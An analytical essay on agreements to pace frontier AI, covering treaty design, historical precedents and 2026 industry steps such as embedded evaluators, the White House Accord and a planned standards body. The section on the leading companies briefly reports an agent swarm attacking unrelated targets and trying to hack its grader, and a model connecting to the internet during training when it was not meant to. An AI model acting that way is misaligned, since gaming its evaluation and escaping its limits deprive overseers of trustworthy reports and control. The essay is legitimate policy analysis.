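Finke would let a party withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country that hasn't signed, and was far behind, gets enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. The members would need to be free of the cap before that country could overtake them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, although the quickest planned gigawatt-scale site would take twelve.

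Faster construction would require a shorter notice period, while reliable chip tracking could allow a longer notice period by giving members earlier warning. Four months is already fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international agreements. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

This reasoning fits a race against outsiders better than one between the United States and China. When a member withdraws, its rival needs time to respond, which favours a longer notice period. Helfer cites evidence that treaties tend to have longer notice periods when states have reason to cheat. At METR's estimated rate of progress, the length of tasks AI can handle would slightly more than double in four months. A leader could also prepare its chips and data centres before giving notice, and the laggard would have to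 catch up on those too.

### Racing towards the deadline

A known expiry date gives the parties a reason to prepare for the agreement's end. Forethought warns that they might race for the strongest position in the next negotiation, and that the original deal might then collapse. Finke adds that developers who expect the limits to lapse can use the remaining time to prepare for rapid development afterward. The agreement could restrict those preparations too, but that would make it harder to enforce. An expiry date would also give lobbyists a specific date to focus their efforts on.

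The deadline also weakens the threat of retaliation. In the earlier example, cooperation was worth 1 unit a year to each side and hostility 0.4. Suppose cheating brings a one-off gain of 2 units. In a permanent agreement, a cheater would lose 5.4 units in today's terms to retaliation, so neither side cheats. When the agreement has four years left and hostility is certain to follow its end, a cheater would lose only about 1.9 units, so each side gains more than it loses by cheating. But if each side expects the other to cheat at that point, the agreement effectively ends four years early, and the same reasoning applies to the years before.

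The prospect of renewal can stop this. With these numbers, if honest parties had at least a 37% chance of making the agreement permanent when it expired, neither would gain by cheating, even on the last day. Coffee exporters could reasonably expect another agreement, but a laggard in AI has less reason to expect one if the leader may no longer need it. Raising the limits in small steps would help, because there would be less to gain from cheating on any particular day. It would also help to keep the old terms in force by default until the parties agree on new ones.

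### Do early agreements bind people too soon?

Signing early preserves the most insurance, but it also makes people decide when they understand least about what they are giving up. Forethought considers this the main objection to early deals. The worry is that people will later see that their reasoning was poor even given what they could have known, which is different from regretting the loss of a fair bet that was no mistake to take.

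In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little money, and a few insiders became extremely rich. A government that signed away most of its influence over AI could make a similar mistake on behalf of everyone it governs, including people not yet born.

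As a safeguard, Forethought proposes capping how much anyone can commit, for example at 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. The proposal is meant for individuals, but it would suit states surprisingly well. Suppose the winner of the race had to give the loser a tenth of its 10,000 units. At even odds and with logarithmic utility, this promise would make the race worth about 3,000 units to each side instead of 100. A leader with a 90% chance of winning would value it at about 7,225 units, compared with 3,981 from racing without a deal. The gains are this large because the transfer removes the worst outcome, and a risk-neutral party would not benefit in this way. The promise would still have to be enforceable against the winner.

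Forethought also suggests rules for voiding a deal if a party seriously misjudged it. Courts already release people from some contracts signed under duress or by mistake, but poor judgement alone isn't enough. The parties could let a future AI model they agree on decide whether the deal was badly conceived. Somebody would still have to choose the standard and distinguish mistakes from regret. A voluntary clause would also do little to protect the people most likely to sign a reckless deal, since they might leave it out.

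Between great powers, a rule that voids an agreement when a party misunderstood its terms could become another easy way out. A country that pulled ahead would have a strong incentive to claim that it had misunderstood the original terms. Voiding the agreement also couldn't erase what a rival's inspectors had already learned.

Forethought admits that none of its safeguards is foolproof and that they could block good deals, but is confident that allowing some early deals with safeguards is better than allowing none. Refusing to sign could also remove options, since one country might win outright and impose its choices on everyone. The objection to early deals is strongest against a permanent division of resources and weaker against inspection rights or training limits, which the parties can revise as they learn. The parties could therefore review the technical limits every year or two while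 making a basic guarantee against domination last much longer.

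## Have leading powers accepted binding oversight before?

Nobody has tried to guarantee a rival against domination by AI, but leading powers have faced similar choices about atomic bombs, battleships and satellites. The table compares what the leader conceded in each case and how long the arrangement lasted.

| Case | Who led | How secure the lead looked | What the leader conceded | How long it lasted |
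|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | The United States, the only country with atomic bombs | Most officials expected to stay ahead for many years | It offered to give up its bombs in the final stage | It never began |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | The United States, in its capacity to build warships | It depended on Congress paying for the ships | Unfinished battleships and the right to outbuild its rivals | Until the end of 1936 |
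| Intelsat, 1964 | The United States, in communications satellites | Everyone expected it to shrink | Some control at once and its majority later | Until 2001, with new terms from 1973 |

Governments that might lose power at home have also had to decide whether to let independent courts restrain them, and their choices test the insurance argument more directly.

### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He then proposed that the United States put atomic energy under international control and eventually give up its bombs.

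The proposal adapted an earlier American plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, written largely by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and other experts. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that these experts didn't think inspections would be enough. They wanted a UN authority to own the world's uranium and do all the dangerous work. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would be left with all of them if the agreement collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied on openness and cooperation for enforcement instead of immediate punishment.

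Baruch made the terms much harsher. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no country could use its Security Council veto to prevent it. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would keep its bombs until the last stage. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could learn where the Soviet uranium was and then walk away with little to lose. Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, objected at the time that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining chips, its uranium and its scientific progress, and would have to reveal both at once under the plan.

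Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, and each would punish violations under its own laws. The United States would have had to disarm before it could be confident that nobody else was building a bomb. In December, ten members of the commission voted for the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively killed it.

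Historians disagree about whether the American offer was sincere. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* calls the offer an early and serious attempt at control. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a 2026 post about the plan's lessons for AI, calls the American side of the bargain a "pinky promise". Zaidi and Dafoe find that Oppenheimer's group believed in its plan, but that by mid-1946 the US administration was negotiating only for propaganda. The Soviet Union also wanted propaganda, along with information about the American programme.

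A fairer offer would probably have failed too. Stalin had committed to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspections. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan had more than enough reasons to fail.

American overconfidence was one of them. In 1944, the government's science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant warned that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the high-grade uranium to do so. One US war plan assumed the American monopoly would probably last until 1956, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. In the insurance model, a leader as confident as Groves would accept a deal only if it got almost everything. If the administration had believed Bush and Conant, it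 would have had a reason to offer more.

The American monopoly on atomic bombs didn't become a decisive advantage. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and it didn't know which sites to hit to stop the Soviet atomic programme. Several generals and writers called for a preventive war, but an attack would probably have led to a Soviet invasion of Europe, and the American public was tired of fighting.

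### The Washington Naval Treaty

The United States accepted binding naval limits alongside its rivals in 1922. After the First World War, it had the money and shipyards to outbuild both Britain and Japan. But when Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a naval conference in Washington in November 1921, he offered to scrap thirty American battleships and battlecruisers, half of them still under construction, if the others made similar cuts. The resulting treaty limited each country's total tonnage of such ships.

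| Country | Limit in tons | Share of the American limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% |
| Britain | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% |

With a few exceptions, the countries also stopped building these ships for ten years.

The American lead was mostly theoretical, because Congress was reluctant to pay for the fleet that the shipyards could build. The treaty gave the United States equality with Britain and a comfortable margin over Japan without that expense. A related agreement replaced the Anglo-Japanese alliance, which had worried American planners. In return, the United States promised not to build new fortifications in Guam or the Philippines, although they would have made it easier to fight Japan in Japanese waters.

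Japan had asked to be allowed 70% of the American tonnage. American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams and learned that its delegates could accept 60%, so the American negotiators held out for that. Codebreaking got around the problem Fearon describes, that rivals have reason to hide what they would settle for, but it does not build trust.

The Washington Naval Treaty's limits on battleships were easy to check, because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. Competition moved to cruisers, since the treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not how many a country could build. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed most of that gap.

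Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio. Japan demanded equality, and in December 1934 it gave the required two years' notice that it would leave. So the country that was behind ended the treaty, after almost fifteen years. More generous terms might have kept Japan in for longer, but by then it had already seized Manchuria and may have wanted to be free of limits whatever the ratio. The other parties at least had time to start building warships again, while parties to an AI agreement might not have time to respond if a rival left.

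### Intelsat

Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network, is an example of a leader sharing control of the technology itself. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, proposes it as a model for a joint project to build AGI.

In the early 1960s, the United States was far enough ahead in communications satellites to build a network alone. It committed to a shared one before consulting any other country, because it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War and imposing an American system on them would have defeated that purpose. It also wanted to prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a monopoly that served mainly rich countries. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they didn't have the technology.

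Under the 1964 interim agreements for Intelsat, the international satellite network, members' votes depended on their expected use of the network. The United States started with 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without it. But fourteen kinds of important decisions also needed 12.5% of the votes from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days, the share needed from other members fell to 8.5% for some decisions, including those on budgets and launches. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system, and members had free access to its inventions and technical data.

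Everyone expected the American lead to shrink. The Europeans accepted weak terms in 1964 partly because the United States promised to negotiate permanent ones later, when Europe would be in a stronger position. The Americans tried to prolong the interim period as much as possible. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share of the vote at 40% and took management away from COMSAT by 1979. Intelsat operated on those terms until it was privatised in 2001.

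The United States gave up later influence in return for moving quickly and controlling the early decisions. For example, it got the satellites it wanted, which stay above the same point on Earth and could serve poor countries with cheaper ground stations. Forethought thinks the United States might make a similar trade over AGI, but would be less willing if it expected its dominance to grow. Automated AI research could lead it to expect this.

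Intelsat is weaker evidence that a leader would share control with a rival. The United States kept the negotiations among a few allies, partly because it feared that the Soviet Union would delay talks at the UN. The Soviet Union set up its own, much smaller system in 1971. If the United States had lost its lead in satellites, it would also have lost money and prestige, but not its independence.

The United States needs its allies more in AI than it did in satellites, because it relies on Taiwan for advanced chips and on the Netherlands for the machines that make them, and this gives the allies a stronger claim to a share of control. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, MacAskill draws heavily on Intelsat for a project that would have a monopoly on AGI and make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. A monopoly held by the United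 States and its allies might protect the allies well, but it would confirm China's worst fears. Forethought acknowledges that including China could reduce the risk of war, but thinks a small group of allies is much more feasible. One commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* doubts that even such a group could keep the technology from spreading.

### Why governments accept independent courts

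A government that controls the legislature could often ignore or weaken the courts. Stephenson (2003), in *When the Devil Turns …*, explains why it might not want to. If parties take turns in power, each may accept limits while it governs in return for protection when it is in opposition. In Stephenson's model, this works only if politics is competitive enough, judges are moderate enough, and the parties are sufficiently risk-averse and forward-looking. A preliminary empirical test supported the model.

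A simple example shows how these conditions interact. Suppose that without an independent court, being in power is worth 1 unit of utility a year and being in opposition is worth 0. With a court, being in power is worth 0.8 and being in opposition 0.4. The total is higher with the court because the parties are risk-averse. Let h be the governing party's chance of being in power in any future year, and suppose again that a unit next year is worth 0.9 today. If the party destroys the court, nobody can bring it back. The party should keep the court if:

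0.8 + 9 × (0.8h + 0.4(1 − h)) ≥ 1 + 9h

This holds if h is at most about 63%. If the party valued next year only half as much as this year, the limit would fall to 33%. If it valued the future as before but a stricter court left the governing party only 0.6, the limit would be 44%. So a party fairly sure of staying in power has little reason to want a court, just as a leader fairly sure of winning the AI race has little reason to want an agreement.

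The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg made the insurance argument in 2003, when he compared new constitutional courts in Taiwan, Mongolia and South Korea and argued that politicians created stronger courts where they were less sure of winning future elections. The political scientist Jodi Finkel found the same motive in Mexico, where one party, the PRI, had governed since 1929. In 1994, President Ernesto Zedillo's government let a third of a legislative chamber's members challenge new laws in the Supreme Court. The PRI lost its majority in the lower house in 1997 and the presidency in 2000.

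The timing fits the insurance theory, but Zedillo may also have hoped to restore public trust after a year that included an armed uprising and the murder of his party's original presidential candidate. The insurance was also limited, because the court needed the votes of eight of its eleven justices to strike down a law.

Broader studies suggest that competition is only part of the explanation. Aydın's *Judicial Independence across Democratic Regimes* (2013) examined 97 democracies and found that the effect of political competition on judicial independence varies with the quality of democracy. *Political Competition and Judicial Independence* offers a different explanation, in which courts gain independence when legislatures are ineffective and people turn to judges to settle policy questions. Courts could then become powerful even if no party wanted insurance.

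### Who wanted a binding human-rights court?

After the Second World War, European governments negotiated a human-rights convention that could let their own citizens take them to an international court. *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (Moravcsik, 2000) examines which governments wanted the court's authority to be compulsory and individuals to have an automatic right to bring cases.

| Type of government | Supported both | Opposed or abstained on at least one |
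|---|---|---|
| New democracies | 6: Austria, France, Iceland, Ireland, Italy, West Germany | 0 |
| Established democracies | 1: Belgium | 6: Britain, Denmark, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden |
| Unstable or incomplete democracies | 0 | 2: Greece, Turkey |

If support among the thirteen democracies had been unrelated to their age, there would have been about a 0.4% chance of a split this extreme, with the new democracies more supportive. That figure assumes the countries decided independently, which they didn't, but the pattern is still striking.

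Moravcsik argues that the new democracies wanted to bind their successors. The Communist Party was France's largest by votes, and Hitler and Mussolini had both first taken office by constitutional means. A government that feared such a successor could accept some interference in its own laws in return for a court that would give warning under a later government. Established democracies would face the same interference but didn't expect to need the protection.

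Two other theories fit the evidence less well. If great powers impose human-rights rules on weaker states, Britain should have led the campaign, and if democracies spread their ideals by persuasion, the oldest democracies should have led it. Moravcsik found no record of threats or bribes and little sign that anyone had changed a government's mind, though Belgium did change its position late in the talks.

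British records show that ministers in a secure government believed the country already respected nearly all the rights in question. But a ministerial brief warned that allowing individual complaints would invite "Communists, crooks, and cranks of every type" to sue. Such risks seem small, but the British saw no benefit at home to outweigh them. Britain signed only after negotiators had made both the court's authority and the right to bring cases optional.

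Later behaviour complicates this explanation. *Why Governments Cede Sovereignty* points out that Italy and France, two early supporters of a compulsory court, accepted its authority only in 1973 and 1974, after Denmark, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg (all by 1958) and Britain (1966). A government's support for a binding institution during negotiations may therefore be a poor predictor of when it will accept that institution's authority. Yet over a longer period, the study found strong evidence from participation in the European and Inter-American human-rights courts that governments join to protect democracy.

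*Human Rights Institutions, Sovereignty Costs and Democratization* (Hafner-Burton, Mansfield and Pevehouse, 2013) also found that democratizing countries are especially likely to join human-rights institutions that place heavy limits on their members' sovereignty. These governments may be guarding against a future dictator, but they may also want to prove their intentions to voters and investors, or be responding to rewards such as a path to European Union membership.

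### How far do these cases apply to AI?

Doubt about the future made leaders more willing to share control in most of these cases. The Americans who created Intelsat expected their lead to shrink, Mexico's governing party was losing its hold on power, and Europe's new democracies feared what might replace them. The Americans in 1946 and the British in 1950 felt safer and offered less. The naval treaty fits this pattern only partly, because the United States doubted its willingness to pay for a lead more than its ability to build one. Domestic politics and money may therefore affect an AI leader's willingness to share control as much as a rival's progress does.

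The successful agreements also let the leader keep much of its advantage. The United States kept a larger fleet than Japan and, for nine years, a majority in Intelsat. Neither agreement required it to expose its secrets to a hostile power before getting anything in return, whereas the Baruch Plan would have required this of the Soviet Union.

However, none of these leaders signed while expecting its lead to become permanent. A party that loses an election can win the next one, and a navy that falls behind can build more ships. Zaidi and Dafoe note that even extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, while the strategic value of AI has no obvious limit. A side that gained a decisive advantage in AI would never again need the protection of joint oversight. History therefore supports the idea that leaders will accept binding oversight when they are unsure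 of keeping their lead, but not that they will still comply once their lead is permanent.

Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that governments controlled early nuclear technology, while private companies develop most AI. A president who wanted to trade away part of America's lead would need the companies' cooperation or the power to compel it. The bombing of Hiroshima had shown everyone what atomic weapons could do, whereas many of the dangers of AI are still theoretical.

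The human-rights courts suggest that leaders might accept binding oversight to restrain their successors, even if they don't fear a foreign rival. An American president who expected to beat China might still accept outside inspectors, partly out of worry about how the next president would use powerful AI. The founders of the European court expected it to work mainly by alerting voters, judges and legislators at home. AI inspectors could alert Congress in the same way, provided that Congress could still act on the warning.

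## Will the leading AI companies bind themselves to one another?

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators some of the access that their own employees have. The idea came from *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive published on 12 September (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He was also alarmed by an incident at OpenAI, in which a swarm of the company's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them.

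Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access so they can check its training methods as well as its finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments such as China's.

Anthropic promised to take the first step regardless of what its rivals did, but the second step depends on them. Amodei wrote that parts of the second step would need government support. He thought a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

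Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours and said his company would also bring in evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct and pointed to his own July proposal for a standards body, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". But he later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Most of the race would continue under Musk's version, because a company can use an unreleased model to build a better one.

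The chief executives also disagreed about who should be in charge. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared their positions in July. Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block a model's release. Hassabis preferred an industry-funded body, overseen by the government, that would start with voluntary reviews. Altman proposed a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies.

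### What it costs to slow down alone

OpenAI and Anthropic have since slowed down on their own. On 20 September, one of OpenAI's internal models connected to the internet during training, which it wasn't supposed to be able to do. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models and resumed training 11 days later, according to Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026). Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that the company had moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and was moving over 100 more employees. Smaller-scale research continued.

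If one developer stopped making progress while a rival continued at the rate METR estimated, the rival's models would be able to handle tasks about 7% longer after 11 days and 30% longer after six weeks. The actual gap was probably smaller, at least for Anthropic, since its research didn't stop. OpenAI has admitted that its pause hurt its competitiveness.

On 30 November, both companies asked for rules that would apply to everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. One of the speed limits would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence could surpass people. The limits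 would rise as safety improved. Infobae points out that the two men named no figure, deadline or referee, and gave the government no role.

A leader does much better under a common rule than by pausing alone. Suppose a company is two months ahead. If only that company waits 90 days between models, it falls about a month behind, but if every company waits, it stays two months ahead. Amodei's rule is therefore the kind of agreement a leader would prefer, according to the models of shared catastrophe. It does not protect the companies that are behind from losing.

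Even so, the companies have been slow to agree. In October, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, Altman took his staff through three proposals the industry had discussed, and getting all the frontier developers to agree on one looked difficult.

### Who lets the evaluators in, and who can edit them?

In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff members access similar to that of its own employees, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for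 delays.

The redactions in METR's October assessment of Anthropic showed that those exceptions matter. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that neither company has delivered the full access it promised, largely because each has intellectual property to protect.

Still, the evaluators make other promises easier to believe. An evaluator working inside Anthropic could check whether it had really delayed a training run. Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, says evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. He expects voluntary standards to work better with evaluators in place.

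Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has promised its rivals that it will keep working with the evaluators. If OpenAI ended its agreements with them, Anthropic would have no claim against it.

### The Accord and the planned standards body

The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on 29 September. Others at the meeting did not, including Microsoft's chief executive and the founder of Amazon, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The one-page text describes four layers of control:

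- technical controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and stop it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, so a company could pick a lenient auditor and still comply. Joining didn't require a good record either, since xAI joined after Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave it a failing grade in July.

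The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which might one day become law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while presidential adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a more permanent organisation, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* said that month that the companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but they had announced no launch by early December.

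According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting accidents, accredit auditors, and spell out how companies should keep promises they have already made. The founders hadn't decided who could join or whether SAFA would test models itself.

The companies first wanted to create a regulator with the government. According to 李, the White House drafted an order for one, but the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected in public. The White House then told the three companies to agree among themselves before it did anything more.

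Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, describes FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers, as the model for SAFA. But the law requires most brokers that deal with the public to belong to FINRA. FINRA can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises its work. Without a similar law, a company could leave SAFA and keep selling the same AI models.

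| Arrangement | What holds a company to it | What happens if the company leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Its own agreements with the evaluators | Bad publicity, but no claim by rivals |
| White House Accord | A signature | No legal penalty |
| SAFA | Nothing yet | The founders have announced no rules |
| A company's own safety framework | A California law, for large developers | It can change the framework, but risks a fine for breaking the current one |
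| Amodei's proposed federal law | The law itself, if Congress passes one | It can't leave, and a regulator could block its models |

### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a published safety framework, which describes the dangers a company tests for and the safeguards it will add. Some of these promises weaken if a competitor is careless. For example, OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully add to the overall risk.

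Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar clause. If a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its safeguards, because it would then be adding little to the total risk. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with one that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Google DeepMind says in its framework that its recommended safeguards would protect society only if all relevant developers used similar ones.

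Each company has an understandable reason for its clause, but together the clauses let the least careful developer loosen everyone else's standards. The threat to relax could in theory deter a rival from lowering its standards, like the threat of retaliation in a repeated game, but only if the rival cares how others respond. A company that has already decided to ignore the danger may welcome competitors who do the same, since they make its own conduct easier to defend.

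California's SB 53 makes the frameworks partly binding by requiring large developers to publish one and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. OpenAI, with reported revenue of about $50 billion a year, takes in that much roughly every ten minutes. thezvi adds that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to satisfy this law alongside its main safety policy, so the legally binding document may not be the more demanding one.

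### Is it legal to slow down together?

On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) and Google. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make the subscriptions less valuable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

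The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. For many agreements between competitors, such as common technical standards, American courts weigh the benefits against the harm. They are much harsher on outright agreements to fix prices or limit output, and safety has been a weak defense. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose members refused to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court rejected the idea that competition itself could be the danger. In 1969, the Justice Department sued American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the carmakers settled without a trial.

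Shared tests and accident reports would therefore probably be easier to defend than a promise to train smaller models or release them later. That promise matters most for pacing, but it also looks most like a limit on output.

To win, the subscribers also have to prove that an agreement existed. Their main evidence is that the other three chief executives publicly endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. This evidence seems weak, because competitors are free to hold the same opinion, and the companies hadn't agreed on any particular limit. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs trace the coordination back to July, when the labs signed a statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". That pressure could equally explain why each lab wanted a rule that applied to everyone.

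Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work on common safety requirements. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Altman was talking about giving people confidence in safety, which may well not require a waiver, and Amodei had acknowledged that only some forms of coordination were legally difficult.

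A waiver could take several forms. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to sue them, but this wouldn't stop a private lawsuit like the one in California. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection by giving companies a defence in court if they follow a voluntary agreement under government supervision. Congress could also write a new exemption. None of these looked likely in September, when President Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax.

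Asking Congress for a law is legally safer because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may lobby together, even for rules that would hurt other competitors. So Amodei's shift from coordination in September to legislation in November also reduced Anthropic's legal risk.

### A safety measure or a cartel?

Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), he argues that a large lab can spread the fixed costs of audits and risk assessments over one family of models, but that these costs would crush businesses that build many small custom ones. This is a fair objection to rules that cover every model, but a much weaker one to rules that apply only to the frontier, where a training run is already very expensive.

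In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition is pushing the industry towards the worst outcomes and wants regulation, but he doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. Amodei proposed slowing the race when Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public, and a rule that keeps competitors in their current order benefits the leader most.

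SAFA is the arrangement most exposed to this criticism. Three competitors would decide which models count as frontier models and therefore which companies need testing. They don't expect to cover Meta or most open-source developers at first, but could later. According to 李, some people in the industry told The Information that the standards could become a barrier to entry.

Amodei's proposed law is harder to explain as an attempt to form a cartel. An industry that wants protection from Congress usually asks for a federal law that overrides stricter state laws, and for immunity from lawsuits if it complies. Amodei would instead let states pass stricter laws in most areas and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. He also wants a regulator with the power to block Anthropic's own models.

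The companies are also still competing on price. OpenAI and Anthropic each launched a cheaper model on 22 September. This is only mild evidence that they aren't colluding, because nobody had accused them of fixing prices, and being sued for collusion four days earlier may have given them a reason to appear competitive.

The cartel charge and the safety case can both be true, because a slowdown could prevent a disaster and also protect the leaders' profits. The protection of their profits is why they might agree to it. It matters who sets the limits and whether a newcomer that meets the safety standard can enter. Karpf's objection would apply much less to a public regulator with published criteria than to a private body with three founders.

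### Designs that would bind more tightly

In 2023, when frontier models were far weaker, Jonas Schuett and Jide Alaga proposed a way to link the companies' decisions. Under the scheme in their paper, *Coordinated Pausing*, every developer would test its models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain kinds of research, and the others would pause related work once they learned of the failure. They would resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

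They describe four versions. In the weakest, companies pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they agree in advance on when to pause. In the third, they hire the same auditor, and all of them pause if any company's model fails. In the fourth, the law requires testing and pausing. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 resembled the first step of the weakest version, since OpenAI stopped after its own model misbehaved and its rivals had no obligation to join it.

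The joint pause removes most of the penalty for admitting a problem, because competitors can't use the time to overtake the company that admits it. But it also gives a company that is behind a reason to hope for failures, since another company's bad result would stop the leader, and this is one argument for the common auditor. Antitrust law is the main obstacle to the second and third versions.

Another approach makes each company help pay for accidents that its rivals can't fully cover. If there were five developers and one had an accident that caused $100 billion of damage, it might be able to pay only $20 billion. Under shared residual liability, the other four would cover the remaining $80 billion, or $20 billion each. If better inspections cut the yearly chance of such an accident from 2% to 1%, each of the four would save $200 million a year on average. Without shared liability, they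 would save nothing and have much less reason to care how their rival behaved.

Trout (2025) favours a carefully designed legal mandate that would encourage AI developers to form a specialised insurer or a mutual that they own together. But shared liability can't pay for a catastrophe that ruins all five companies, and if it were voluntary, the most careful developers would have the least reason to join.

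American nuclear operators are already subject to shared liability and peer inspection. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each operator buys private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every operator must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, for a pool of roughly $16 billion.

US nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body, in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. Teams that include engineers from other companies inspect each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. The public doesn't see the grades, but the chief executives hear them in front of one another. The operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. An operator that left INPO would therefore put its insurance at risk, which gives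 INPO leverage over its members.

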